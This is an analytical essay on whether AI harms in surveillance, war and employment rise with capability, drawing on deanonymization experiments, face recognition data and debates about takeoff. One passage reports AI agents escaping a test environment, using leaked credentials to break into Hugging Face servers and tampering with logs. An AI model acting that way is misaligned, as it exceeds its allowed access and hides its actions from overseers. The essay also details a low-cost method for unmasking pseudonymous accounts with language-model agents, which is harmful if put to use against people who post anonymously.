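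Some limits on AI use will probably hold. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. But leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision, just as generals have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Such limits mainly protect the people who own the systems and do much less for a family whose house is on a target list by mistake. The view that adoption and institutions set the pace is therefore more convincing about jobs than about covert surveillance or war, where adoption may still be slow, but for reasons that have little to do with the victims.

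### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, but its first argument doesn't depend on this. It says Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

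The adopters who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies, a step that doesn't happen in the scenario until late 2026. The contracts don't show that the systems were used in the field, but in this case adoption started earlier than even forecasters known for predicting fast change had expected.

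Their second argument is that sufficiently capable AI would overcome the bottlenecks itself. It could adapt to an organization, learn on the job and even influence officials to remove bureaucratic obstacles. It might also need much less data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns rather than any fixed limit. A reader objected in the comments that people may learn to drive quickly because evolution has given them much of the necessary skill. Still, if the argument is right, f in the formula above approaches 1 and the limit on the speedup disappears. Slow effects so far would not refute it, since electricity also took decades to raise productivity measurably.

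Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the bottlenecks are outside the AI system, so improving its technical design can't remove them. For instance, a more intelligent model doesn't change a law that requires a clinical trial or make the patients in the trial recover sooner. They add that many of these bottlenecks *should* be outside the system. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

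The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. Carlini brought them together to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think such systems can't be built in a laboratory alone and need a long period of learning from real-world use. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

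Whether AI can remove a bottleneck probably depends on what kind it is. Some bottlenecks consist of work, such as the help OpenAI's engineers give customers like John Deere in setting up its products, and better AI agents could presumably take over much of that. Others involve waiting, as when a trial has to find out whether patients are still alive after five years. Others exist because a person or institution refuses permission, such as a judge who won't approve a search, and AI can't remove these unless it persuades whoever is refusing or finds a way around them. In covert surveillance and war, the official who could refuse is often the one who wants the system, so those uses could speed up with far less capable AI than it would take to transform a whole economy.

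## Three views that deny a steady rise in harm

One view is that officials who want to watch or punish people may not need very good software, so harm depends less on the latest model than on who holds the system and what stops them from misusing it. Other people think better systems do less harm, because they make fewer mistakes and raise incomes. Still others expect the worst harm to come as a jump, so today's harms would be a poor guide to it.

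### Weak systems in powerful hands

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in countries ranging from liberal democracies to a closed autocracy.

| System | Where | What it does | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read license plates in more than 6,000 cities | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passersby | Expanding |
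| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, the Netherlands | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | Dropped after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Pools data on residents, especially Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Recognizes faces in the metro | Expanding |

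They followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that help a government do things like arrest people before a protest, single out a minority or escape accountability. They expected these features to differ a lot between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both, in different combinations.

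One such feature is pooled data. The Xinjiang platform combines medical, utility and location records with a database of used cars. Sfera draws on passport and public-service records. Flock's cameras in the United States connect to national police databases, some of which are reportedly often wrong or out of date.

Gaps in the law also allow harm. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services. Britain has a patchwork of recommendations instead of a law on face recognition, so the police officers who run face recognition vans largely decide for themselves when using them is proportionate. American homeowners' associations own the license plate data that their cameras collect, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits.

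Human checks also fail in practice. American officers must log a reason for each license plate search, but they often enter something too vague to audit. Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged.

The best evidence that weak systems are enough comes from Xinjiang. The cameras there use advanced computer vision, but according to investigative reports, simple rules determine whom the police detain. These crude rules did not prevent mass detention. Moscow introduced Sfera as a way to pay metro fares, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism does not depend on highly capable models, and want governments to treat it as a current risk regardless of what frontier models can do next.

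However, the study by Sania and colleagues can't show that capability is irrelevant. They chose six systems that use AI for surveillance or predictive policing and have enough public documentation in English. They did not compare a weak version of any system with a strong one, so they could not see what an improvement does. All six may already have been past some threshold of capability. Moscow's police could hardly have picked 141 protesters out of metro crowds with the face recognition of the 1990s. Sania and colleagues also write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of surveillance, which is Carlini's argument for why harm should rise.

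The finding about democracies is also weaker than it sounds, because the comparison records whether a feature is present, not how much damage it does. A vague entry in an American search log and a detention camp in Xinjiang both count as signs of authoritarian practice. Amsterdam's is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled. In tests it did worse than the process it was meant to replace and was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch. One case doesn't prove much, but it suggests that institutions affect how long a bad system survives.

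Someone who holds this view could reply that harm depends on a system's capability multiplied by its owner's power. A better model would then do a lot of extra harm in Xinjiang, where little restrains the police, and almost none in a city that drops systems when they fail a test. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that capability matters, but can still argue for putting most of the effort into restraining the owners.

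Power also affects which systems get built. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people at more and more things, tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. They would rather fund tools that help people work together, and they cite Wikipedia as an example of what such tools can achieve. If they are right, rising capability is partly a result of who has power, as well as a source of power.

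### Whether "AI" has a single level of capability

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the idea that AI as a whole is improving. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in the 1950s for a grant proposal, and she says it was a marketing term even then. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and produce text. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even when they share components. If she is right, a better chatbot is no reason to expect better face matching, and a question about "AI progress" has no single answer.

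Bender is mostly right about face matching but less convincing about language models, since new versions tend to improve at many tasks at once. Even so, checking which capability has improved is useful before attributing a particular harm to it.

Bender also thinks companies exaggerate what their products can do. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling their warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The word "unsubstantiated" is hard to defend now that models complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Her point about distraction doesn't depend on that word, since a company can build a very capable model and still mistreat the people who label its data. AlgorithmWatch (2025), which studies the social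 effects of automated systems, makes a milder version of this point. It takes long-term risks seriously but says that superintelligence gets too much attention when existing models already need urgent governance.

On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender criticized plans to put "random text generators" into crucial military systems. Bender worries here about unreliable software, while Sania and colleagues worry mostly about software that does what a repressive owner wants. People who say that weak systems already do harm often have both problems in mind, but better models should reduce only the harm from unreliability.

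### The case that better systems do less harm

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks armed robots could eventually spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. People have slaughtered civilians in wars for millennia, and Arkin (2015) doubts that anyone can reform them. A robot could therefore make mistakes and still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Arkin gives several reasons why robots might follow the laws of war better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it hasn't clearly identified a target. It can have better sensors than a person and combine information from more sources. It doesn't get angry. It could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfillment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down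 an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a mixed team, robots could also report soldiers who break the laws of war.

Arkin attaches many conditions to this. He wants a moratorium on these weapons while researchers find out whether they can save civilians. After that, he would allow them only for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and only alongside human soldiers. He would use them in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to meet civilians. In another article, he says governments should ban the technology if it can't reduce collateral damage.

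Even if Arkin is right about the robots, armies may not use them as he recommends. Designers choose the confidence threshold at which a robot fires, and a commander who cares more about speed than about civilians can have it lowered. A government that risks machines instead of soldiers may also be more willing to go to war. Arkin would address these risks by regulating how armies use the weapons and letting people override them, but that depends on governments accepting limits.

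Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, makes a broader claim with fewer conditions. Shin (2023), in *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly…’*, reports that he expects AI to reduce deaths in war by helping leaders make better tactical decisions. He says that people who fear unemployment commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines make the same goods with less labor, prices fall and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. If AI takes those jobs too, he expects the cycle to repeat and wages to rise further.

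David George, a partner at Andreessen's firm, restates the argument in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) describes George's historical examples in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of US employment in the early 20th century, while farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved to factories, offices and hospitals. By George's figures, about a million bookkeepers lost their jobs to the spreadsheet, and the economy gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

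The economist Anton Korinek objects that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, labor will become "optional for the economy". It is correct to reject the lump-of-labor fallacy, but doing so shows only that the amount of work can grow. If AI is also good at the new jobs, as Amodei expects, Andreessen's cycle stops raising wages.

The Carnegie Endowment reduces the dispute to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Andreessen's own argument relies partly on institutions. Fortune (2025) reports his view that AI can already outperform people in medicine and law, but that rules and licensing keep it from spreading widely there. The law, rather than better AI, is therefore protecting workers in those fields.

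Andreessen Horowitz has also invested billions in AI companies, which would suffer if the public came to see AI as a destroyer of jobs. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Lichtenberg points out that the consequences of being wrong are lopsided. If Andreessen is mistaken, millions of people will need a safety net, and nobody has built one for job losses on that scale.

### The Jevons paradox and surveillance

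George also appeals to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. If an accountant's work gets ten times cheaper, businesses may want more than ten times as much of it, and the number of accountants grows. This is a reasonable argument about accountants, but it weakens the claim that accurate systems do less harm, because people may use those systems so much more that total harm rises.

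Suppose that when the cost of something falls by a factor b, people use b^ε times as much of it, where ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. If each unit of accounting also takes b times less labor, the number of accountants changes by a factor of

b^ε / b

which is more than 1 only if ε is more than 1. Now suppose that a face search gets b times cheaper and causes a wrongful arrest a times less often. Total wrongful arrests change by a factor of

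b^ε / a

If the price of a search falls to a tenth and the error rate falls to a third, wrongful arrests increase whenever ε, the price elasticity of demand for searches, is above about 0.48. That is about half the elasticity that demand for accounting must have for the number of accountants to grow.

The numbers are invented, and demand for some harmful uses may hardly respond to price. An air force doesn't necessarily bomb more houses because bombs are cheaper. Accuracy could also improve faster than costs fall. But anyone who expects cheaper AI both to create jobs and to reduce the total harm from surveillance needs to explain why businesses would buy so much more of it while police forces wouldn't.

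### A jump that today's harms don't predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the worst harm will come with little warning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI much more capable than humanity would kill everyone, because its goals would differ from ours. In an online supplement, *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they say AI provides "great wealth and power right up until it crosses some critical threshold", so they could agree with Andreessen about much of what happens before then.

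*Will there be warning shots?* argues against expecting damage to be proportional to capability. It says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. Chimpanzees have no space program, even though their brains are much like human brains and a third to a quarter the size.

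*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* also gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k others, a reaction that starts with N neutrons has an expected N × k^n after n generations. If it starts with 1,000 neutrons and k is 0.99, the expected number after 1,000 generations is about 0.04, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. If k is 1.01, the expected number is about 21 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and k differs by only 2 percent.

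So a smooth curve of capability, such as METR's time horizons, doesn't guarantee a smooth curve of harm. AI might have a similar threshold where recursive self-improvement begins. But Yudkowsky and Soares say their case requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether that takes a month or twenty years.

Clara Collier thinks Yudkowsky's arguments depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, she argues that if AI improves gradually, people will have more than one chance to learn to control it, so studying today's systems would be useful and failure would not be certain. She adds that progress has been fairly predictable so far. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments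 don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier still disagrees.

Collier is partly talking about a different jump from Yudkowsky and Soares. A chess player who improves a little every month will eventually go from losing to an opponent to beating them. In the same way, harm could jump while capability rises smoothly. But the player would win an occasional game before winning most of them, and the opponent would notice. Collier's argument depends on early failures that people survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies would learn much. NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew because they understood every part of the spacecraft. But when a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares say, its developers retrain it until the behavior is rare, without finding out what caused it.

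The events of 2026 partly support both views. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how AI agents got out of a test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tampered with logs. People noticed, as Collier would expect, and AI safety dominated public debate in September. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, a conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares would not want a government to draw. Sinha instead thinks that talk of "rogue" machines misdirects public concern and derails the law.

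Yudkowsky and Soares accept that job loss and similar harms are real, but in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* they say the remedies for those harms mostly won't prevent superintelligence. Carlini is more hopeful that rules for early harms could expand to cover later ones. An essay in Noema also argues that work on surveillance and military misuse can reduce the risk of extinction. Whether it does depends on the rule, since a limit on police face searches wouldn't stop a company from training a stronger model, but keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would help with both military misuse and the risk of extinction.

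In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also allows for a jump, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The five views compared

The discontinuity view is the hardest to test safely, because the clearest evidence for it would be the catastrophe itself.

| View | What drives harm | What the next gain in capability does | What would count against it |
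|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with capability (Carlini, Amodei) | Cheap machine labor that replaces costly or unwilling people | Makes more abuses affordable, or moves AI closer to replacing most workers | Years of flat harm while cheap, capable models are widely available |
| Adoption and institutions set the pace (Narayanan and Kapoor) | The spread of AI through organizations, and the rules they work under | Little at first, then more as organizations change | A sudden rise in unemployment across many occupations soon after a gain in capability |
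| Power and use (Sania and colleagues) | Owners with pooled data and few restraints | Little where owners face real limits, and nothing that abuse has to wait for | Much more harm after an agency changes only its model, with the same data, powers and oversight |
| Accuracy and prosperity (Arkin on war, Andreessen on war and jobs) | Human error in war, and slow growth | Reduces the harm per use and raises incomes | More civilian deaths because armies adopt more accurate weapons, or falling wages as AI takes over new jobs too |
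| Discontinuity (Yudkowsky and Soares) | AI that surpasses humanity and has other goals | Brings more wealth and power, unless it crosses the threshold | Many years in which AI far more capable than people remains under control |

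## How better AI changes surveillance

Watching a population takes four steps. Someone collects information, links the records that belong to the same person, interprets them and acts on them, for instance by sending officers to an address. Better AI makes some of these steps much cheaper and does little for others, so its effect depends on which step was limiting the surveillance.

Collecting data about people became cheap long before language models. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they meet, from spying, which records what they say. Phones, credit cards and apps made surveillance nearly free, but spying still needed people to listen. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes what happened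 when an agency collected more data than people could review. After Edward Snowden exposed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection, the agency had to tell Congress what it had achieved for billions of dollars. It could point to one case, an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group.

Older surveillance tools usually link records from two datasets where both contain the same name or phone number, and analysts have to sort the material into categories first. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that US immigration officers have used to connect government and commercial records. A language model can read raw text and connect two records with no name or number in common if they seem to describe the same person. Analysts can also use it to search for people by trait, for example by asking who in a dataset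 is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

Acting on what surveillance finds has changed least, except for penalties that take very little labor to impose. Just Security mentions refusing an immigration benefit, ordering extra questioning at the border, and adding someone to a watchlist that is almost impossible to get off.

### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

People who post under a made-up name usually leave enough clues, such as a city, an employer and a hobby, for a patient investigator to identify them. Most stay anonymous because nobody will spend hours investigating them. This protection is called *practical obscurity*. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests whether language models remove it.

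To avoid exposing people who were hiding their identities, the researchers chose 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave a description of each person to an AI agent that could search the web, and asked it who the person was. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no usable answer for the rest. Its *precision*, the share of its identifications that were right, was 90 percent. Its *recall*, the share of all 338 members it identified correctly, was 67 percent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

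The same team tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists (27 percent) and apparently got two others wrong, though nobody can check these matches with certainty. This result may be a better guide to how well the method works when someone has tried to hide a person's identity, but scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish papers about the work they describe.

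A separate experiment measured how much each improvement in method helps. The team took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their baseline was an older technique that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Embedding search turns each profile and account into a list of numbers, then picks the account whose list is most similar to the profile's. In the last two rows of the table, language models also compare the closest candidates and either choose one or decline to answer.

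| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matching technique | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search plus low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search plus high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 90 percent precision, language models raised recall from almost nothing to more than half, which looks like a threshold. More reasoning didn't raise recall further at that precision, but at 99 percent precision it raised recall from 36.0 to 45.1 percent. So in this test the extra capability was useful mainly to someone who wanted to be nearly certain. A secret police force willing to get one name in ten wrong could use the setting with less reasoning.

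This doesn't hold for every task. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum to the same users' comments in others, high reasoning effort raised recall at every level of precision. At 90 percent precision, recall rose from 5.2 to 8.5 percent. These users had left far fewer clues. About half had mentioned only one film in both sets of comments, and recall for them was 3.1 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for users who had mentioned ten or more. Better reasoning probably helps most when there are few clues, so it would mainly threaten people who have been careful about what they post.

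Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. The experiment also guaranteed that every person had an account to find. A government that searched a forum for everyone on a list would find that many of them had never used it. The team gives a formula for what this does to precision:

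precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people on the list who have an account, and T is recall. M is how often the method picks the wrong account for someone who has one, and F is how often it picks an account for someone who has none. Suppose T is 50 percent and M and F are both 1 percent. If everyone on the list has an account, 98 percent of the identifications are right. If only one person in 100 has an account, only a third of the identifications are right, even though T, M and F are the same.

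The paper reports that when only one person in 10,000 has a matching account, its methods can still find about 9 percent of those matches at 90 percent precision. But the test was too small to confirm that precision. It included only 5,000 people with no matching account, and the methods would have to wrongly pick an account for only about one in a million such people.

### The cost of a million profiles

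According to the paper, the change is in cost more than in skill, because the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice. At $1 to $4 each, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million. Human investigators would cost $120 million if they needed three hours per profile at $40 an hour. A year's 13-fold fall in price would cut the AI cost to about $77,000 to $308,000. Roodman measured that rate on exams and games, not on this task, and web searches may not get cheaper as fast as models do.

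According to Just Security, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and antiwar groups during the Vietnam War and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Running the AI agent on 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000, or perhaps the pay of two or three analysts. The comparison is rough because the Army's agents also infiltrated groups in person.

Cheap searches also produce many mistakes. The agent wrongly named 25 of 338 people, or 7.4 percent. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary accounts, even though the agent would correctly identify fewer of their owners. If it correctly identified 20 percent of a million account owners, it would name 200,000 people correctly and about 74,000 wrongly, so more than a quarter of the names would be wrong. Each wrong name could belong to someone who had nothing to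 do with the account. Officials may not catch the mistakes because, according to Just Security, an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for acting on a false one.

Websites could make this harder by limiting how much user data anyone can download, and AI companies could watch for misuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies can stop such misuse, since each part of the job looks like ordinary summarizing or searching. Their research provides figures for Carlini's argument about cheap labor, but it isn't independent support because he advised on it. The models in the experiment date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this.

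### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied government purchases from face recognition companies. Purchases give some evidence of what governments do with such tools, which an experiment on willing LinkedIn users can't. Among almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from these companies. They compared these contracts with 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020, covering protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts.

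Unrest led local security agencies to buy more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the next quarter. Police departments that had bought the technology were hiring fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best evidence for Carlini and Amodei's claim that AI can replace the labor that repression needs.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with a lot of unrest buy a lot of AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police department can choose. In simplified form, they estimated

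unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

where "AI" is how much face recognition an area's security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is how favorable conditions were to unrest. If *c* is negative, good protest weather leads to less unrest in places where the police own more AI. In the main estimate, *b* is about 0.92 and *c* is about −0.23. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how much areas differ from one another. So one standard deviation more AI weakens the effect of the weather by a quarter. For AI and cameras together, Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at half, and their coefficients imply slightly more.

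Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that footage was of little use until software could interpret it. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also had no clear effect on unrest. This is evidence against the idea that the areas buying AI were simply better run.

Police departments chose how much AI to buy, so areas that bought more may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. In two of the four versions, the main result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The unrest data come from news reports, which the Chinese state can censor, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive events. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

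The study's biggest limit as evidence on the link between capability and harm is that it counted contracts. An area with more contracts had more AI, but not necessarily better AI. The study supports the view that harm follows adoption, and it shows that fear of unrest drives adoption. It does not show what happens when the software improves and nothing else changes.

It also shows that repression can improve the software. Companies that won a contract after local unrest released about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including commercial ones, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. If face recognition improves as repression increases in China, part of the reason is that spending on repression funds the research.

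### Fewer errors per search, many more searches

Face recognition has become very accurate under good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well programs find a face in a large collection of photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put the miss rate of one of the best programs, from the Japanese company NEC, at 0.15 percent. In August 2026 a French company, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced in the trade site asmag that it had come first in the latest round's search of 12 million people's mugshots, and that its error rate on border photographs was more than 40 percent lower than that of its 2025 program.

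Some published figures may be wrong. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* gives another vendor's miss rate as just below 0.001 percent. The correct figure is probably 0.1 percent, because 0.001 percent would mean the best programs had improved about 150-fold in a year.

The miss rate measures how often a program fails to find a guilty person, so it does not show an innocent person's risk of being arrested because of a false match. Even when accuracy improves, the number of false matches can rise if there are more searches. A 1 percent rate of false matches produces 10 of them in 1,000 searches, while a 0.1 percent rate produces 100 in 100,000 searches.

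British figures suggest that volume can grow this way. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports more than 250,000 searches in 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report just over half a million searches of the national police database from 2018 to 2024. If the two counts cover the same searches, police ran about half of the seven-year total in 2024, roughly six times the yearly average for 2018 to 2023. The rate of false matches would then have had to fall to a sixth of its earlier level to keep the number of false matches from rising. A government *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* now puts the volume at over 25,000 searches a month.

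Police can also choose how many errors they get. A face recognition program gives each possible match a score and returns only those above some threshold. Wilding and Boffey write that in September 2024, British police chiefs learned their program was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and a month later the chiefs reversed the order.

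The program was the same before and after, so capability caused neither change. Later tests by the National Physical Laboratory, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, measured the bias. When the program should have returned no match, it returned one in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people.

Better software could help a lot here. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* says the top programs in recent NIST tests show very small differences between groups, and the Home Office has bought a replacement for the British program that had no statistically significant bias in testing. Police chose useful leads over a strict threshold because the old program couldn't provide both, but a better program can.

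### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares passersby with a watchlist and makes very few errors per face scanned. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year, with a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were from Black ethnic backgrounds, though the police say the sample is too small to show bias. The Metropolitan Police's own report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), says the cameras led to 962 arrests in that period.

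Western Australia's police reported similar results after a five-month trial. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which cites the Guardian, they scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine false alerts. The police gave the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is the share of scanned faces that led to a false alert. Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) instead divides the false alerts by the 292 alerts the system raised, which gives an error rate of 3.08 percent. That figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, because officers stop people only after an alert.

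The privacy group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false. That is about three false alerts per million faces, the same rate as in the rest of London, but at the stations the system apparently never correctly recognized anyone on the watchlist. As with the forum accounts, precision depends on how many of the people scanned are worth finding, which better software can't change.

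A low rate of false alerts may also encourage police to scan many more people. At three false alerts per million faces, a network that scanned 10 million faces a day would wrongly flag about 11,000 people a year. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition in March 2026, according to the UK Parliament's science office, POST. Most false alerts end in a conversation, but even that can be unpleasant. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

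### Wrongful arrests

*More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, by Lauren Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. The ACLU has represented some of them. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

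The 14 arrests are spread quite evenly over time: two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, and three in 2025. Known arrests did not fall even though face recognition improved a great deal in those years, but the list is too incomplete to show a trend. It includes only one case from New York City, where the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Cases can also take years to become public.

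Kimberlee Williams, for instance, spent six months in jail in 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and someone on the list ran it through a face recognition program and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the suspect's picture with one of Williams and thought they looked alike. They did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland, though her social media posts would have shown that she wasn't.

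More accurate software might have avoided that match, but it would not have fixed the investigation, and most of the other cases have similar failures. New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was visibly not pregnant. In at least seven cases, police put the person the program had picked into a photo lineup, and a witness chose that person. A lineup is a poor check on the program because the program picks people who look like the suspect. A better program might even make the check worse by finding closer lookalikes in a bigger database.

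Written safeguards have not been enough to prevent this. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), from a company that sells face recognition software, reports that about 8,700 of some 26,000 New York police searches had no supervisor's check. In Britain, the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* said that police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the program's bias. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate later found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The inspectorate had urged police in 2025 to search the database before closing any investigation.

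Detroit shows how rules can reduce the use of facial recognition when police follow them. After three wrongful arrests and a legal settlement in 2024, its police can no longer seek an arrest warrant with only a face match and a photo lineup. Searches have fallen by 91 percent since 2023, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The ACLU's list has no wrongful arrest in Detroit after February 2023, though cases emerge slowly, so this doesn't prove that there were none. With 91 percent fewer searches, even an elevenfold rise in errors per search would not increase the total number of errors.

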